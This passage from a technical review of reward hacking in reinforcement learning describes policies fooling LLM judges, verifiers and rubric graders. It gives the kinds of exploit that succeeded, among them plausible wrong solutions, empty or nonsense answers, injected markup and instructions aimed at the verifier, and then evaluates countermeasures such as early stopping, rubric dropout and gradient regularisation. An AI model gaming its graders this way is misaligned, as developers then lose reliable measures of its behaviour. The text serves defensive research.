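Wang measures how deeply a policy fools a judge by dividing the rise in the judge's false-positive rate by the largest rise possible. For the smaller policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rate rose by 31 points out of a possible 84, which gives a value of 0.37. Across the 12 pairs, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 and an interval of −0.94 to −0.14. The larger judge in each model family was also fooled less deeply than the smaller one. Size was a poor predictor across families, as the 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges had values of 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

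Another theory is that hacking depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Wang tested this by comparing judge-policy pairs chosen in advance. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the smaller policy, and the 7-billion one had 4.9 times as many as the larger policy. The false-positive rate reached half of its possible rise after about 26 steps in the first pair and 90 in the second, although the theory predicts slower hacking in the first pair, where the gap was wider. A second comparison also counted against the theory, but 12 pairs are too few to rule out an effect of the gap.

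The policy's KL divergence from its starting point also differed between the pairs. When the false-positive rate had risen 30% of the way to its possible maximum, the divergence was 5 to 7 nats in the first pair and 14 to 16 in the second. A KL limit that suits one judge could therefore be far too loose or too strict for another.

### What the fooled judges accepted

Most of the wrong answers the judge accepted looked like ordinary schoolwork. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but added 5 + 8 + 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored this solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

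Wang classified 220 wrong answers that the judge had accepted by their first mistake. The plan was wrong in 127 (a step was missing, for example), the arithmetic was wrong in 54, and the policy had misread a quantity in 28. In all but one pair, the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected. A filter for strange or very long text would have caught few of the accepted ones.

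### A trained verifier that failed in training

A judge with a reference answer has an easier task, but policies can exploit it too. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter judge they had used to review a rule's rejections. This raised its precision and recall on a fixed test. They then used it in the same role to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, and had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint.

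The training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the training reward jumped, while GPT-4o's score didn't rise and later dropped steeply, and training eventually collapsed. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6 on six benchmarks, barely above the 55.0 from the rule alone and below the 57.3 from the rule with the untrained judge. The trained judge produced a worse policy than the untrained one despite its higher measured accuracy.

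Most of the successful exploits were answers with almost no content or long stretches of meaningless text, unlike the plausible solutions in Wang's runs. One likely reason is that Wang's judges had to assess a full solution, whereas this verifier compared a final answer with a key and received any answer the rule couldn't match.

Huang and colleagues then tested verifiers on 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems, including contentless answers, nonsense, unsupported claims of correctness, distracting markup and instructions aimed at the verifier. Verifiers that write out a judgement accepted between 0% and 78% of the deceptive answers, depending on the model and the kind of deception. Fine-tuning their own verifier raised its acceptance of one kind from 22% to 35%. Larger models accepted fewer deceptive answers on average, but Qwen2.5-72B still accepted 1.2% overall, and the mathematics-trained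 version of the same size accepted 12.0%.

Other policies have learned to exploit such weaknesses without being steered towards them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the same content-free opening phrase. In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

### Over-optimising a rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies with rubric rewards and found a rise and fall similar to the one Gao and colleagues reported. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini grading the rollouts. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, both graded the policy's responses to questions from separate benchmarks. Sonnet's verdicts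 served as the gold score.

On the medical questions, both scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On the science questions, the gold score fell by almost 22 points from a peak of 67.5%.

The smaller policies lost a larger share of their peak gold score. The largest policy's score fell by 10% on medicine and 25% on science from its peak to its average over steps 400 to 600, while the two smaller policies' scores fell by 17% to 18% on medicine and 32% to 34% on science. These figures come from one run per setting.

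Almost all of GPT-4o mini's mistakes favoured the policy. It wrongly withheld credit on at most 3.1% of criteria. Many rubrics share generic criteria, such as clear organisation, so a layout that satisfies one of them earns reward on many prompts. A shared wrong answer spread under the same condition in Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment. Late in training, the policy's responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. By then, every science response also hit the length limit, so truncation may account for some of the science decline.

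A stronger judge fixes only part of the problem, because the rubric can leave out what matters. Gupta and Joshi summarise experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues that separate the judge's errors from the rubric's gaps. The share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak medical judge, but didn't grow with a strong one. Yet when other judges compared whole responses without a rubric, they still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had apparently learned to meet the written criteria while getting worse on qualities that the rubric didn't mention. Gupta and Joshi caution that this result rests on very few runs.

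### Checking against a gold judge and stopping early

The most direct countermeasure is to do during training what these researchers did for measurement:

1. Set aside prompts that training never uses.
2. Every 20 steps or so, save the policy and have the gold judge grade its responses to those prompts.
3. Stop when the gold score has fallen for several checks in a row, and keep the checkpoint with the highest score.

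Stopping the 8-billion-parameter medical run at its peak would have saved 360 of 600 steps and given a final score of about 31% instead of 28%. Stopping the science run at its peak would have given about 67% instead of 46%. The gain in a real run would be a little smaller, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

The checks are affordable because they cover so few responses. Grading 100 responses at each of 30 checks would cost about $400 at the price Plesner and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 4.6, and much less with a cheaper gold judge. A sample of 100 would reveal the 22-point drop in science but could easily miss the 3-point drop in medicine, because Xie and colleagues' scores on 100 questions had a margin of error of about ±7 points. Using the same prompts at every check narrows this margin for comparisons between checkpoints.

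Early stopping can only keep a gain that training has already produced. Wang's runs produced almost no gain, so stopping early would only have limited the damage. In Huang and colleagues' hacked run, the best checkpoint was only 0.6 points better than a policy trained with the rule alone.

A gold grader can also show a fall in accuracy that did not happen. Two of Wang's runs with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge stopped using the required answer marker. An extractor that accepted only marked answers put their accuracy at 1% and 6%, but a looser one showed no fall.

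The more serious risk is that the gold judge shares the training judge's weaknesses. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias can't make one score fall while the other rises. But if the policy learns to fool both judges, both scores rise and the developer sees nothing wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training against reasoning judges produced responses that also fooled the gold judge. They also cite an estimate that nine leading judges make such similar errors that together they are worth only about two independent votes.

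A gold judge from another model family may help somewhat. In Wang's test, the wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama-3.2-3B, but those that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges partly fooled it. For mathematics, checking against an answer key avoids the problem altogether.

### Changing the rubric at every step

To counter over-optimisation, Yang and colleagues remove a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All rollouts for one prompt share the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, and a program ignores the verdicts on the removed criteria, so the method adds no judge calls.

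Suppose one response beats its group's average by 6 points on a single criterion, and another beats the average by 1 point on each of six criteria. With the full rubric, both are 6 points ahead. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, both are 3 points ahead on average, but the first is ahead by either 6 points or nothing, while the second is usually ahead by 2 to 4. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broadly better response does. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it explains their results.

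The table gives gold scores. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions | Policy | Peak without dropout | Late score without dropout | Late score, 30% removed | Late score, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
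| Science | 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised late scores by up to 7 points, and only one setting showed no benefit. The advantage lasted when Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two passes through the data. But every late score was still below the peak that the same policy reached without dropout, and dropout hardly changed the peaks. A developer who can measure the gold score often would therefore gain more from stopping at the right time. Dropout is more useful for limiting the decline when developers stop late or can't measure the gold score often.

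In medical runs with the largest policy, dropout that removed 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower late score than no dropout, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated the rollouts in a group also made the result worse, with a late score of 27.0.

Random removal works less well if a rubric states the same requirement twice. At a 50% removal rate, both copies disappear only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one copy remains and still rewards the same trick. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or removed each group as a unit, which further improved the gold score for every policy size in both subjects.

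### Steering away from fragile rewards

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the training algorithm instead of the reward. They argue that hacked rewards are often fragile. For example, a wrong answer might fool a judge only when it has one particular layout, so a small change to the policy's weights would lose the reward. A good answer should keep its reward under many such changes.

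The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next update, tends to be large around fragile rewards. Gradient regularisation therefore subtracts a penalty for its size:

objective = average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update so that the gradient shrinks. Both calculations use the same rollouts and rewards, so the method needs no extra rollouts or judge calls. On MATH, the update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06, while generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds.

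Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K using either a rule-based reward or scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which rated correctness from 1 to 5. Unlike Wang's judges, this one received the correct answer. The table gives the accuracy of the trained policies.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
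| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the judge's score rose sharply while the policies learned to write unnecessary brackets and markup, and the larger policy lost nearly all its accuracy. Gradient regularisation prevented this and beat the KL penalty in every column. Still, both policies did better with the rule and no penalty than with the judge and gradient regularisation, so where a good rule exists, using it helps more than adding regularisation to a weak judge.

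This comparison may overstate the advantage of gradient regularisation over the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either penalty for these runs, and each result for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy comes from a single run. When they tuned both penalties, in experiments with trained reward models on general requests, gradient regularisation's win rate was 1.6 percentage points higher than the KL penalty's for policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and 6.4 points higher for one with 3 billion.

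Gradient regularisation can also make a smaller judge sufficient. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained with regularisation against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge was about as accurate as one trained without regularisation against a 4-billion-parameter judge. The first run took 84 minutes on eight GPUs and the second took 88, so the first was only about 5% shorter.

A simpler variant keeps the KL penalty but regularly resets the reference policy to the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues found that this also leads to smaller gradients if training continues long enough between resets. On a summarisation task judged by a gold reward model, the resets raised a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 54.1% to 70.2% but barely changed the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

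The size of the gradient could also serve as a warning that needs no extra computation, since it rose when hacking began in the GSM8K runs. However, Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could steer a policy towards a wrong answer whose reward isn't fragile. Nobody has tested the method against the plausible mistakes in Wang's runs, which may be of this kind because a judge that misses a wrong sum will probably miss it in many phrasings.

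### Verifiers that are harder to fool

Huang and colleagues had more success with xVerify-3B, a verifier trained to output a verdict without writing any reasoning. It accepted at most about 1% of the main kinds of deceptive answer. When they used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose to 21.7%, compared with 15.3% for the rule alone and 20.4% for the rule with the untrained judge.

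They suggest two reasons. A verifier that writes out its reasoning gives a deceptive answer more chances to mislead it, and training only on correct-or-incorrect labels teaches a model to ignore irrelevant text. Giving direct verdicts can't be enough, because Wang's judges did that and failed badly, with neither a reference answer nor any training as verifiers. A reference answer isn't enough either, since the judges in Huang and colleagues' hacked run and in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments both had one. A judge that combined direct verdicts, a reference answer and training as a verifier held up, but only in one reported run, on mathematics. Open-ended tasks often have no reference answer.

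A developer can also retrain a judge on the exploits that a search found. In Li, Wu and Liu's experiments, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, retraining cut the average number of wrongly accepted responses per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that occurred with the original judge. Another search against the retrained judges still found new exploits, which worked between 9% and 31% of the time.
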